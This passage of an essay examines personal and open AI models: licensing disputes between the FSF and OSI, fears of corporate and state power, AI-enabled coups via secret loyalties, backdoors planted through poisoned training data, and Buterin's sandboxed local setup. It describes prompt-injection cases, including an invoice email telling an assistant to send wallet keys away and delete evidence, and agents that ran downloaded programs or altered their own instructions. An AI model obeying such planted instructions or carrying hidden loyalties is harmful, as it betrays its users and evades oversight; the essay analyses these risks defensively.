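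Stallman also thinks the restrictions are wrong in principle. He argues that a company that sells pens should have no say over what people write with them, even though somebody will use a pen to order a dissident's torture. This comparison has the same limits as the one with a knife. But in a 2023 speech, reported in FOSS Force's *Richard Stallman Talks Red Hat, AI, and Ethical Software Licenses*, he said that governments should outlaw harmful uses of AI such as deepfakes. He considers it undemocratic for private developers to make that decision through a licence.

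Stallman differs sharply from Timothy May, who looked forward to software that no government could regulate. Stallman wants users to control their programs, but he also wants legislatures to regulate what people do to each other. His principles support personal models, but he would not see it as a benefit if those models left a democratic state unable to enforce its laws.

A reader of FOSS Force replied that free-software licences impose conditions too. The GNU General Public License, for example, requires people who distribute a changed program to provide its source code. This is a fair objection to the view that licences should contain no conditions. The movement answers that its conditions stop people from taking the four freedoms away from the next user, and leave everyone free to run the program for any purpose.

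In April 2026, the FSF applied the old argument to the new "Responsible AI" licences, which restrict harmful uses. Its licensing manager called them nonfree and unethical in a post that Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. According to the post, the licences also don't require the release of what users need to control their own computing: the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code. A company can therefore call its model responsible while withholding most of this.

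Supporters of use restrictions could reply that even an imperfect licence lets a developer take a bad actor to court. It is hard to say how often this helps, and *New Tools are Needed* calls for more research on whether the licences are effective. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wrote that omissions in one of the main licences left him unsure how far its drafters wanted to go after unethical uses and how far they wanted to express concern. The clauses probably influence businesses, which have lawyers and something to lose, more than criminals running a copy on their own laptops.

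### What open-source AI must include

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) agrees with the FSF about use. Its definition of open-source AI, published on 28 October 2024, borrows from the four freedoms and requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The OSI states that the freedom to modify includes changing the system's output, which would cover removing refusals. The definition sets no safety limits. In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI treats responsible development and government regulation as a separate discussion.

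The two organisations disagree about training data. OSI asks for the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what it calls "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe all the data, including data they cannot share, and explain how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list any data that is publicly available or for sale, and say where to get it.

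The Open Source AI Definition is unclear about whether developers must share any training data. BigDATAwire (2024) interprets it as not requiring them to do so, and the definition's text requires only descriptions and lists. But the FAQ requires developers to share any data that people may legally copy and redistribute.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where a hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but not publish them. Copyright law, which varies by country, can create the same problem. If developers had to release all their training data, OSI argues, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche while closed companies kept training on any data they could lawfully use. OSI also denies that training data is a model's source code. Programmers rarely change a finished model by editing its original data and retraining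 from scratch, so in OSI's view the data need not be part of the preferred form for making changes.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition terrible. He wrote that allowing secret training data makes no sense, because that data is how a neural network gets its program. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, would treat the data as source code and demand its release. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes both men but finds Perens's rule too general to be of much use.

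The FSF's position is stricter than OSI's, but it has not settled on a final text. It says it cannot call a machine-learning application free unless all the training data, and the scripts that process it, respect the four freedoms. In slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, it added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In cases like the hospital, the FSF would still consider a model trained on private medical records nonfree, but says using it might be ethically excusable if it did something vital, such as diagnosing disease. Even then, the software would have to be free, and people would need a reasonable way to retrain the model.

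In the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, an OSI supporter argued that the two sides are closer than they look, since the FSF also does not consider data to be source code in the usual sense and accepts some good reasons for withholding it. Both points are true, and for the hospital's patient data the dispute is mostly about a label. It matters more for ordinary language models, because OSI would let a developer describe unshareable data and still call the model open source, while the FSF would withhold the word "free" and keep pressing for the data. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, has debated a proposal that is also stricter than OSI's definition.

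Most models that people run at home would satisfy neither organisation, because they come as weights without the training code or a proper account of the data. When OSI's volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM came from BigScience, the research group that helped to write one of the RAIL licences, and OSI thought it would probably pass if its legal terms changed.

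An owner who has only the weights can already alter a model's tone, habits and refusals, so Hartford's kind of ownership does not require the training data. The data would help a great deal if she wanted to know what the model learned and from whom, or whether somebody trained a hidden behaviour into it. She could hardly afford to use it to retrain a leading model, but a university or a group of volunteers might retrain a smaller one and publish it for her to run.

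## The case for resisting AI held by companies and states

Hartford's argument is about one person and one computer, but other programmers care more about how AI will affect society. They expect it to give a few companies and governments an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, and they want capable models to exist outside those organisations before that happens.

In his neuro-punk essay, Artem X makes nearly every point in this political argument. He asserts more than he proves, but better-known writers defend most of his claims. Even some safety researchers share his main fear.

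### Who gains from licensing

Artem X was replying to Amodei, who had proposed that governments license advanced models according to how much computing power goes into them, and block the release of unsafe ones. Artem X sees this as an old trick, in which a large company gives a noble reason for requesting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He thinks any large company would like to keep rivals out, so he doesn't consider Amodei a villain, and he finds most of Amodei's other proposals reasonable or at least worth discussing.

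Licensing can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to. Tests, paperwork and lawyers might cost a group of volunteers almost as much as they cost a giant company, and the volunteers can't afford them. Developers who publish weights also can't promise how strangers will use the model, so a regulator who demands that promise will end up permitting only hosted models. Staff at the licensed companies would then have the full model, while everyone else would get whatever version the companies chose to sell.

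Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire. He thought such rules would concentrate power unsustainably and might undo some of society's gains since the Enlightenment. He prefers open development, so that everyone has the most powerful models and society can work out together how to counter the harms. He admits that the balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself is delicate.

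The investor David Friedberg made the point more crudely on the *All-In* podcast in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *All-In Shreds White House Plan To Shame Open-Source AI Users* (2026), he said that restricting or even labelling open-source AI would create a "regulated monopoly" for closed products. He argued that any group with the power to decide what others may see and use eventually becomes tyrannical, even if it doesn't mean to. He would punish people for what they do with software rather than restrict the software. But his language is out of proportion to the plan he was attacking. American officials had discussed, but not adopted, a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and companies that did so could have kept using them.

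The motive argument is also limited, because a proposal can be sound even if its author would profit from it. The other side has interests too, as Nvidia signed the letter in favour of open weights and sells the chips that run them. The details of a licensing law matter more than who asked for it. A rule that applied only to enormous training runs would not cover the small models that Artem X wants developers to build. It would mostly affect the few companies that can afford to train and publish large ones. His complaint would be much stronger against a rule that also covered small training runs.

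### Feudal lords and their customers

Artem X predicts that businesses in every other industry will come to depend on AI from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, any of which could then ruin a customer by cutting it off. He compares the customers to serfs and expects a new feudal order, with ordinary people at the bottom and corporations fused with the state at the top.

The comparison to feudalism is popular. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot properly inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use. George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company comma.ai and blogs as geohot, makes the same comparison in *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026). According to AI Productivity's summary, *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he argues that when a few labs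 have the chips, the talent and the authority to deploy models, power will concentrate there whoever is in charge, and he does not accuse Altman or Amodei of bad intentions. This is a better argument than Artem X's, which blames corporate greed, because it would still apply if the labs had better-intentioned executives.

AI Productivity objects that serfs could not change lords, whereas a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in about thirty seconds. That is true for someone using a chat window, but a company that has built its products around one model would take much longer, and switching doesn't help when every supplier imposes the same condition. Still, the objection shows that depending on a product differs from depending on a particular seller. When Anthropic turned off its two best models in June 2026, its customers could still buy from OpenAI.

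Hotz himself gives a reason to doubt the comparison. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (July 2026), he dismisses talk of a "perpetual underclass" as hype. He expects AI to create a great deal of value, but he doesn't expect the leading labs to be able to capture it. If they can't, they have little in common with lords who collect rent. The two posts are consistent only if something like a licensing law or a chip shortage keeps competitors away. With enough good open models in circulation, AI would become a commodity like electricity or flour, and its sellers would have to compete on price. Companies that had raised money on the promise of much larger profits would have good reason to fear this, and perhaps to favour regulation that prevents it.

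*Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive thinks it makes no sense for people to run their own models on their computers. Altman may be right that using a company's hosted model is more convenient, but he also has a commercial interest in that view because OpenAI sells access to such models.

Hotz's remedies include several competing families of models, cheap hardware, local inference, and a right to inspect, modify and copy AI systems. Where full openness isn't practical, he would accept systems that outsiders can audit. Competition and audits would reduce dependence even if every model stayed on a company's server, so the feudalism argument supports personal models but doesn't show that they are necessary.

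### Dissidents and identity checks

Artem X fears governments at least as much as companies. He writes that the Chinese authorities already use AI to watch the population, and that Russia is dismantling its internet by throttling services, blocking platforms and criminalising speech. They have done this without especially advanced tools. He thinks that with better AI they could identify dissidents in advance, then monitor and repress them.

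China complicates his case, because its companies have published many of the powerful open models that he welcomes. He guesses that the government encourages this mainly for regime stability and total control, but he gives no evidence, and giving model weights to the whole world would be an odd way to seek total control. Still, a state can let its companies publish models while its police keep using AI against its own citizens, as China does.

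*HRF's AI and Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (Human Rights Foundation, 2025) reports that OpenAI had announced it would require a government-issued identity document from anyone who wanted its latest models through its API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Some users also reported having to submit to a facial scan. A dissident must therefore identify herself or do without the newest models. If she identifies herself, the company may be able to link her name to her questions, and the foundation expects authoritarian governments to ask for such data. The foundation warns that this could happen but does not name any dissident whom an AI company has exposed in this way.

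The foundation advises activists to assume that a company can collect, analyse and trace whatever they type into a public chatbot. It recommends a local model that is cut off from the internet or, failing that, an encrypted service such as Maple. But China's internet regulator made Apple remove Maple from its Chinese app store, on the ground that the app might affect public opinion and "social mobilization". The regulator can't remove a model already saved on someone's laptop in this way.

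The same newsletter provides a better case for removing refusals than Hartford's toaster does. It reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights are public, refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Leaked documents show that Chinese censorship of the subject extends to pictures of one banana and four apples in a line, apparently because they recall the man who stood in front of a column of tanks. DeepSeek's refusal is state policy, and a Chinese user with her own copy of the model can try to train it out.

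However, a private model protects only what its owner tells it. The foundation also reports that Turkey launched 13,000 facial-recognition cameras in March 2025, during a government crackdown on student protests. Having a private model does not make a student less visible to those cameras. Most of the surveillance that Artem X describes uses posts, faces and movements, which governments collect without chatbots. The argument about dissidents is therefore a strong case for private use but a much weaker plan for limiting what states can do.

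### Safety researchers who share the fear

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country has always required the help of other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can resign or talk to the press. The researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to get ahead of everyone else.

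Their fear is close to Artem X's, but they propose different remedies. They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against such uses, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would spread control among institutions that can check one another, without giving the weights to the public.

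Hartford's principle that a model should do what its owner wants conflicts with the aim of preventing AI-assisted coups, because the organiser of a coup needs an AI that obeys him in everything. A model that refuses to help overthrow a government protects people from him only if he cannot remove that safeguard. Defenders of uncensored models could answer that such refusals are worthless if the organiser runs the company that trains the model. Davidson and his colleagues also want audits and several suppliers for this reason.

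In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) warn of a slower process that requires no conspiracy. They start from the resource curse: states that get their money from oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing people's work. They argue that if AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, every powerful state and company will be in a similar position, with little to gain from educating people, paying them well or keeping them content.

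Drago and Laine think the change will come to office work first, starting with the most junior jobs. In their example, an AI system released in 2030 does a junior employee's work faster and better for 10,000 dollars a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. The company stops hiring beginners, later dismisses the ones it has, and then repeats the process one level up. Competition forces reluctant companies to follow. Drago and Laine call this a default path, not a prophecy, and list things that could slow it, including regulation, trade unions and jobs that depend on prestige or local knowledge. Their most speculative suggestion is that some companies might end up with no human employees.

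Artem X calls the state a "stationary bandit", the economist Mancur Olson's term for a ruler who settles down and taxes the same people every year. Olson argued that such a ruler has a reason to let his subjects prosper, since he takes a share of what they produce. Feudal lords also needed their serfs to bring in the harvest. The feudal comparison therefore misses what would be considerably worse about the situation Drago and Laine describe, in which the ruler no longer needs anything his subjects produce.

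They want society to first protect itself against AI catastrophes, then get AI into the hands of ordinary people and make democratic institutions strong enough to keep serving them. For now they want tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them. In the long run they want AI directed by individual users, which is close to what advocates of personal models ask for. Drago has a stake in this future because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach he described in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). It is doubtful that a personal model would give much bargaining power to someone whose employer has the same model and far more computers.

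Drago and Laine put hardening first partly for a political reason. Dangerous attacks lead to calls for central control, so anyone who wants AI to stay widely available should make such attacks harder. Better defences against engineered diseases or hacking would weaken the best argument for restricting access to models.

### Small models and open hardware

Artem X's own programme consists mostly of engineering tasks. He doubts that a useful model needs trillions of weights, and points to Gemma 4, a family of fairly small Google models that handle multi-step tasks surprisingly well for their size. A model might need far fewer weights if it only had to reason and could look up facts in a separate set of documents. He also wants researchers to improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

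He thinks hardware engineers may matter even more. Nvidia dominates the market for the processors that run large models, and he sees no reason it would help people run them on cheap machines. A computer could in principle keep the weights on an ordinary solid-state disk and load only those it needs at each step. The difficulty is moving that much data quickly enough. He regards this as a problem of circuit design, so he appeals to circuit designers to work on open-source graphics processors.

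Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Hobbyists who wanted computers for ordinary people started a movement that led to the Apple II and the personal computer, which is an encouraging precedent for personal AI. But the post is pessimistic about the present, because the United States is falling behind in open-weight models while closed ones face more and more restrictions. The neuro-punks also still lack an equivalent of the chips that were cheap enough for hobbyists to use in home machines in the 1970s.

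### Many eyes on a model

Artem X also argues that closed AI is less safe. He cites the philosophers' story of an AI that is told to improve paperclip production, exterminates humanity and covers the solar system with factories. He reads it as a story about a software bug in a monopolist's hands, and argues that if a closed lab has the only powerful AI, nobody outside can find the bug in time. He would rather have thousands of developers examine and fix AI together, as they do with the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system.

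Programmers know the idea from Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". With source code, a stranger can notice that a program fails, find the faulty line, explain the mistake and submit a correction. Others can read the correction before accepting it, and then everyone who updates the program gets it.

Most of that doesn't apply to weights, which have no faulty line to find. Fine-tuning may stop the bad behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether the fault is gone or only rarer. A thousand volunteers can each retrain a copy, but they can't combine their changes the way Linux developers combine corrections to different parts of a program, so they may end up with a thousand slightly different models.

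Outsiders can still learn a good deal from weights. They can run as many tests as they can afford, without asking the company's permission or being watched by it. Their copy doesn't change, so one laboratory can repeat another's experiment exactly. Researchers can also measure what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, or retrain it to see how easily they can remove its refusals. The customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers. "Many eyes" therefore helps with weights as it does in medicine, where many doctors can study a body that none of them designed, but outsiders can't check weights line by line as a proofreader checks a text.

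Deliberately hidden faults are the hardest case. The Human Rights Foundation, which recommends local models to activists, warns that someone can plant a backdoor by corrupting a small part of the training data, sometimes less than 5 per cent. Subtle changes to the data are "virtually impossible to detect through manual inspection". Testing for a backdoor without knowing its trigger is like guessing a password. More people can make more guesses, but they may never find the right one. Many models are also built from the same popular ones, so one poisoned dataset can affect all of them. A community that relies on using fifty different models for safety may therefore have the same flaw in every one.

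Publishing the training data would help. But an auditor with access to the data, the training records and the staff might well be better at finding the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and his colleagues than thousands of strangers with only the weights. The auditor could also examine the model before release, while strangers could do so only afterwards, when it is too late to withdraw it.

A company can choose a friendly auditor, and a government can order an auditor to keep quiet, but neither can hand-pick or silence everyone who has a copy of a model. Independent testing of published models protects well against a lab that hides ordinary faults, such as bias or censorship, but much less against one that hides a rare and catastrophic fault. Artem X justifies this testing by the danger of catastrophic faults, so his argument depends on it working against them.

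### The price of instability

Artem X does not deny that handing powerful AI to the global developer community could cause "unprecedented political and economic instability", but he says he would much prefer that to either *1984* or *The Terminator*.

The concession doesn't refute him, because someone can accept a serious harm to avoid a worse one, and revolutions against tyrants are rarely orderly. There is also a good argument for ranking the harms as he does. A society may recover from a bad decade, but Drago and Laine fear that AI could make today's power structures permanent. If rulers no longer needed soldiers or workers, their subjects would have few ways to remove them. On that view, even great disorder is worth accepting if people survive it and can still correct their mistakes.

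Hotz came to a similar conclusion after changing his mind about the technology. In July 2026, he wrote in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that nobody could take over the world with a language model's output because the physical world was too awkward, with its wrong parts, slow ships and chips that take three months to make. By November, models were beating him at writing short pieces of code and at programming graphics processors. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), he said he now took AI safety more seriously. He was more scared of AI that improves itself, and of a single winner with enough of a lead to wipe everyone else out, though he still thought that unlikely.

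He would even support a pause in AI development if it could happen by magic. In practice he expects a pause to centralise power, and he would rather take his chances with "Nature" than with "Psychopaths". His politics stayed the same when his estimate of the danger changed greatly, which suggests that they rest mainly on distrust of whoever would enforce the rules. His contrast between nature and psychopaths is weak, because people would be using the uncontrolled models and some of them would be psychopaths.

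Hotz is also relaxed about the disorder. He thinks cyberattacks might disrupt life as much as COVID did, perhaps in 2027, and that people would manage without the internet because they did so for most of history. But most shops, banks and hospitals are no longer organised to work without it, as they were in 1950. Artem X's ranking has a similar gap, since it reflects his own preference, while the instability would fall on millions of people who never chose it.

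He also offers too few futures to choose from. The options between a closed monopoly and AI for everyone include competition among several companies, independent audits, limits on what governments may do with AI, and published models that lack the most dangerous skills. Someone who dreads *1984* might reasonably try those first. And wide release doesn't rule out *The Terminator*, because a fault that could make a monopolist's AI disastrous could also be present in a model that a million people have downloaded.

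The concession weakens Artem X's case most because of how frightened people react. After a serious attack or an economic collapse, they tend to demand order, and governments tend to get emergency powers. Artem X expects states to use AI for control whenever they can, and the upheaval he is willing to accept would give them a very good opportunity. Drago and Laine seem to understand this better, which is why they would strengthen society's defences before spreading the most powerful AI. Advocates of personal models who took their advice would have to care about vaccines and secure software as well as model weights.

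## The case for private AI with safeguards in the user's hands

Vitalik Buterin shares most of Artem X's fears about companies and governments, but he does not accept chaos for the sake of freedom. He thinks that where attacks are easy, whoever is strongest ends up ruling, so anyone who wants AI to stay free also has to make attacks harder.

### Defence and freedom

Buterin named this position d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology and markets. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that people die when it is delayed, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which means speeding up some technologies and not others. He took the idea of choosing between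 technologies from the effective altruists, but emphasised democracy more than they had.

He wants to speed up four kinds of defence:

- physical defence, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail;
- defence against disease, such as air filters, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines;
- cyber defence, such as hardened operating systems, and cryptographic proofs that let someone show she is a citizen of a country without revealing which one;
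- information defence, such as Community Notes, a system on Twitter that picks out the corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of.

Buterin's favourite example of how defence helps freedom is Switzerland, where the provinces hold a great deal of power and many people don't know who the president is. He thinks this works partly because the country's mountains make it hard to invade. The example is weak, since plenty of mountainous countries have had terrible governments. His more general argument is better. If software is secure, the police have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If clean air and quick vaccines can stop an epidemic, governments have less reason to order people to stay at home.

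Personal models play a fairly small part in this plan. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. A man with an immune condition has an assistant on his own device that uses air readings from thousands of other devices to recommend the safest restaurants. The assistant helps him, but the outbreak ends because buildings filter their air, which gives everyone else most of their protection, and because about 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when their testers find the virus.

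In the same essay, Buterin criticises enthusiasts of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He writes that they might prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear most, but if attacking is still easier than defending, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. This is a direct answer to Artem X, who hopes to escape tyranny through a period of instability.

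Buterin also objects to the opposite plan, in which one trusted body develops the most powerful AI. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year lead. He varied the group, and respondents preferred delay every time. They probably already followed him or his subjects, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but they suggest that many people who like technology would rather wait for advanced AI than let one institution control it.

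### A pause button for data centres

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that d/acc would be fine if the world had fifty years to prepare, but that AI far more capable than people might arrive in about six. They argued that the filters and secure software would not be ready by then, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous technology. In 2025 he answered with two kinds of limit he could accept.

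Buterin would start with liability, so that people could sue when an AI does serious damage. He likes the idea of suing users because they decide what to do with a model, and because it gives companies less reason to identify and monitor their customers. But a user may be anonymous or have no money, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop or offer the AI, and even for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into on the way to a catastrophe. A hospital, for example, would then have a strong reason to secure its servers, but it would also be paying for someone else's attack. Since no hospital could pay for a real catastrophe, the rule would have to work by making people afraid enough of liability to take precautions.

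If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that would stop it from working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, each provided a signature every week. The same signatures would serve every machine, so nobody could shut down companies' data centres and leave the army's running. Buterin cares about this because governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

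Laptops would not have the chip. Buterin is trying to keep governments out of people's homes while giving the world a way to slow or stop its largest computers, and he expects that having to go online every week would be too annoying for the scheme to be extended to consumers. The scheme is still a large concession from a defender of personal AI, because models like the one on his laptop are trained in data centres. It also gives each of the three bodies a veto, so a government that gained control of one of them could switch off most of the world's AI.

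Buterin calls both limits stopgaps. He estimates that a laptop can do whatever a supercomputer could about five years earlier, so exempting laptops becomes riskier over time. He hopes the defences will be ready in time. In the longer run, he wants people to join their minds more closely to computers, beginning with brain implants, so that they don't end up as the pets of much cleverer machines. That part of the plan is very speculative, and one can accept the rest of d/acc without it.

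### One malicious email

Buterin applied the same thinking to his own laptop in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He lists six worries: a company may keep or sell what he tells its model, his web searches may reveal information about him, a stranger's text may hijack the model, the model may accidentally leak private data, someone may have trained a backdoor into it, and the ordinary software around it may have bugs. Running the model at home addresses the first worry but not, by itself, the other five.

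Hijacking a language model is easy. As a joke, Buterin put a sentence in his post telling any language model that read it to find all the cryptocurrency wallets it could reach and send the money away. He then took it back and asked for a harmless test payment instead.

Suppose a stranger emails Buterin an invoice with a paragraph instructing his AI assistant to find the keys to his wallets, send them to an outside address, forward the invoice to everyone he knows, and delete the evidence.

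Buterin put a small program between the model and his accounts. The program passes the email to the model because the model is allowed to read all his messages. The model might recognise that the email is a trick, as it recognised the scam he once asked it to write. But he doesn't want to rely on the model noticing, so this example assumes the trick works.

Buterin runs most of his AI inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where a program can access only one folder and anything else he has listed. The hijacked model can't find the keys if they are stored elsewhere. If the model follows the email's instructions to download and run a harmful program, that program is confined to the same folder. The sandbox does not protect the files inside the folder, which the model needs for its work.

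Next, the model tries to send what it has found. The messaging program shows Buterin the recipient and the text, and waits for his approval. He has never heard of the recipient, so he declines. He also declines when the model tries to forward the invoice to his friends. The model cannot delete the evidence either, because the messaging program only lets it read and send messages.

Two risks remain. The model can message Buterin himself without his approval, so a hijacked model could send him a convincing note with a dangerous link. It can also search the web, and a search containing a line from a private email reveals that line to whoever receives the search. To prevent such leaks, Buterin suggests in his post letting only models without internet access read private messages. That would make the assistant safer but noticeably less useful, because it could no longer look up a sender or check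 a train time.

He gives similar advice to people who build wallets for AI agents. An agent might spend up to 100 dollars a day on its own and need its owner's approval to spend more. The wallet should also limit the number of payments and the data attached to them, since payment records are public and a hijacked agent could hide private information in them.

Buterin wants any risky action to require approval from both the human and the model. People get tired and fall for tricks, and they don't study databases of recent scams. Models make mistakes, and attackers can design text to fool them. If the two fail in different ways, an attacker has to fool both. An owner could still overrule the model, but only after a delay or some extra trouble.

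The rule gives less protection against the invoice than it seems to. The email has already hijacked the model, so the model will approve whatever the attacker wants. Buterin is the only check left, and the model may have written the message to look innocent. A separate model that sees only the outgoing message could restore the second check, but someone who approves thirty honest messages a day may still approve the thirty-first without reading it. Buterin warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure.

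### Add-ons and backdoors

Buterin took this trouble because he thinks most of the AI world, including the people who build open-source AI for home use, is "completely and utterly cavalier" about privacy and security. His main example is OpenClaw, the agent program that Summer Yue was using. He quotes security researchers who found that an OpenClaw agent could change its own basic instructions and add new communication channels without asking anyone. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer told their agent to summarise some web pages. One page contained an instruction to download and run a program, and the agent did so.

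Many owners also install skills, which are text files, often bundled with small programs, that teach an agent how to do a particular job, such as using a search engine. One skill in the reports Buterin quotes contained instructions to send data to its author's server, and the owner would not have noticed. The researchers wrote that roughly 15 per cent of the skills they had seen contained malicious instructions. Buterin doesn't say how many skills they had looked at or how they chose them, and people may install the malicious ones far less often than the popular ones, so the figure is a poor guide to an average owner's risk. But even a much lower rate would be worrying for software that can read someone's email.

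He blames the culture around OpenClaw rather than the people who made it. The problem extends beyond amateurs. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has called agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). An encrypted messenger protects a message in transit between phones, but once it arrives, an agent with access to the screen or the files can read it, whether the agent belongs to Microsoft or to a hobbyist.

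A backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into the model, is harder to guard against than a harmful skill, because the owner can read a skill before installing it but can't read the model's weights. Buterin notes that almost all "open" models are released without the data and code that produced them. He gives no example of a popular model with such a backdoor, so he is warning of a possible risk, one of six he raises.

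Buterin's sandbox and confirmation window work against a backdoor much as they do against a malicious email, because neither depends on why the model misbehaves. They help less when the model writes software that he then runs. He hopes to avoid other people's bugs by having AI write small programs for him instead of downloading large, complicated ones, but a model with a backdoor could put a subtle vulnerability in the programs it writes. He would be trusting Alibaba's training instead of code written by thousands of strangers, which other people at least read.

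### Borrowing a stronger model

For his harder work, Buterin still needs models too large for his laptop. He wants to use them without telling a company who he is or what he is doing, and he proposes several layers of protection. A local model could first remove private details from a question. This works for a question about grammar, but less well for one about a divorce, because the answer depends on those details.

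A second layer would hide who is paying. An AI company usually recognises a customer by her account. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, she could prove that she had paid for a request without identifying herself. The company could not use these proofs to link two requests to the same person, but it may still be able to link them by their content, for example if both are about the same obscure lawsuit.

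The company could also recognise her by her internet address. To prevent this, Buterin would send requests through a mixnet, a chain of computers that shuffles many people's messages together before passing them on. Mixing takes time, and it hides users poorly when few people are using the mixnet.

None of this stops the company from reading the question. To prevent that, Buterin proposes trusted execution environments, or TEEs, which are sealed areas inside a processor that the company cannot look into even though it owns the server. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program in the sealed area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the published program. If they match, the device encrypts the question so that only the sealed program can read it, and sends it. The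 program runs the model, encrypts the answer and keeps no record.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, explains how many parts of the system must be secure for this to work. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor that could seal off its code and data in this way. But an ordinary processor handles the user's text before the H100 does, so that processor needs a sealed area too. Users also need to be able to inspect the underlying software, which the cloud company normally supplies, or bring their own. A gap anywhere exposes the text, and a matching fingerprint provides little assurance if nobody competent has read the program.

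Buterin writes that people break trusted execution environments (TEEs) "all the time", but he still thinks they greatly reduce how much information a user reveals, provided that her device checks the signatures. She also has to trust the manufacturer, which is odd for someone in the tradition of the cypherpunks who fought the Clipper chip. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for trust, because it lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. For now it is so slow, and therefore expensive, that anyone who could afford to run a model that way could also afford to run it at home.

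### Confer

Moxie Marlinspike, the pseudonymous engineer who created Signal, has built a chatbot of this kind called Confer. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did for messaging* (Goodin, 2026) describes it as an open-source assistant whose operator, hackers and the police should all be unable to read what users write. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the user's own device creates and stores the key to her conversations, and people with technical knowledge can check which code the server is running.

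Confer hides what its users say better than it hides who they are. When it was new, people on a privacy forum complained in the thread *Confer: end-to-end encryption for AI chats* that they could sign in only with a Google account. A dissident's questions might be safe, but Google could know that she had signed up. Buterin's unlinkable payments and mixnets are meant to hide the user's identity too.

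Its great advantage is that users have to do very little. Few people will build a sandbox, just as few learned to use PGP. But billions got encrypted messages when WhatsApp adopted Signal's method and turned it on by default. Marlinspike wants to repeat this with AI. He has announced that Confer's technology will underpin Meta's AI chat while Confer remains independent. Muffett quotes the announcement in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* and predicts a "safety regulatory meltdown".

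Confer would satisfy some cypherpunks more than others. Eric Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals, and Confer gives its users a good deal of that power. Timothy May wanted tools that keep working when a government objects to them. Confer does not offer this, because it has the drawbacks of any hosted service and a court can order it to shut down. Sealed hardware can also protect a company's ownership of its model. A joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how the technique can keep the user's data confidential and how it can do the same for the model.

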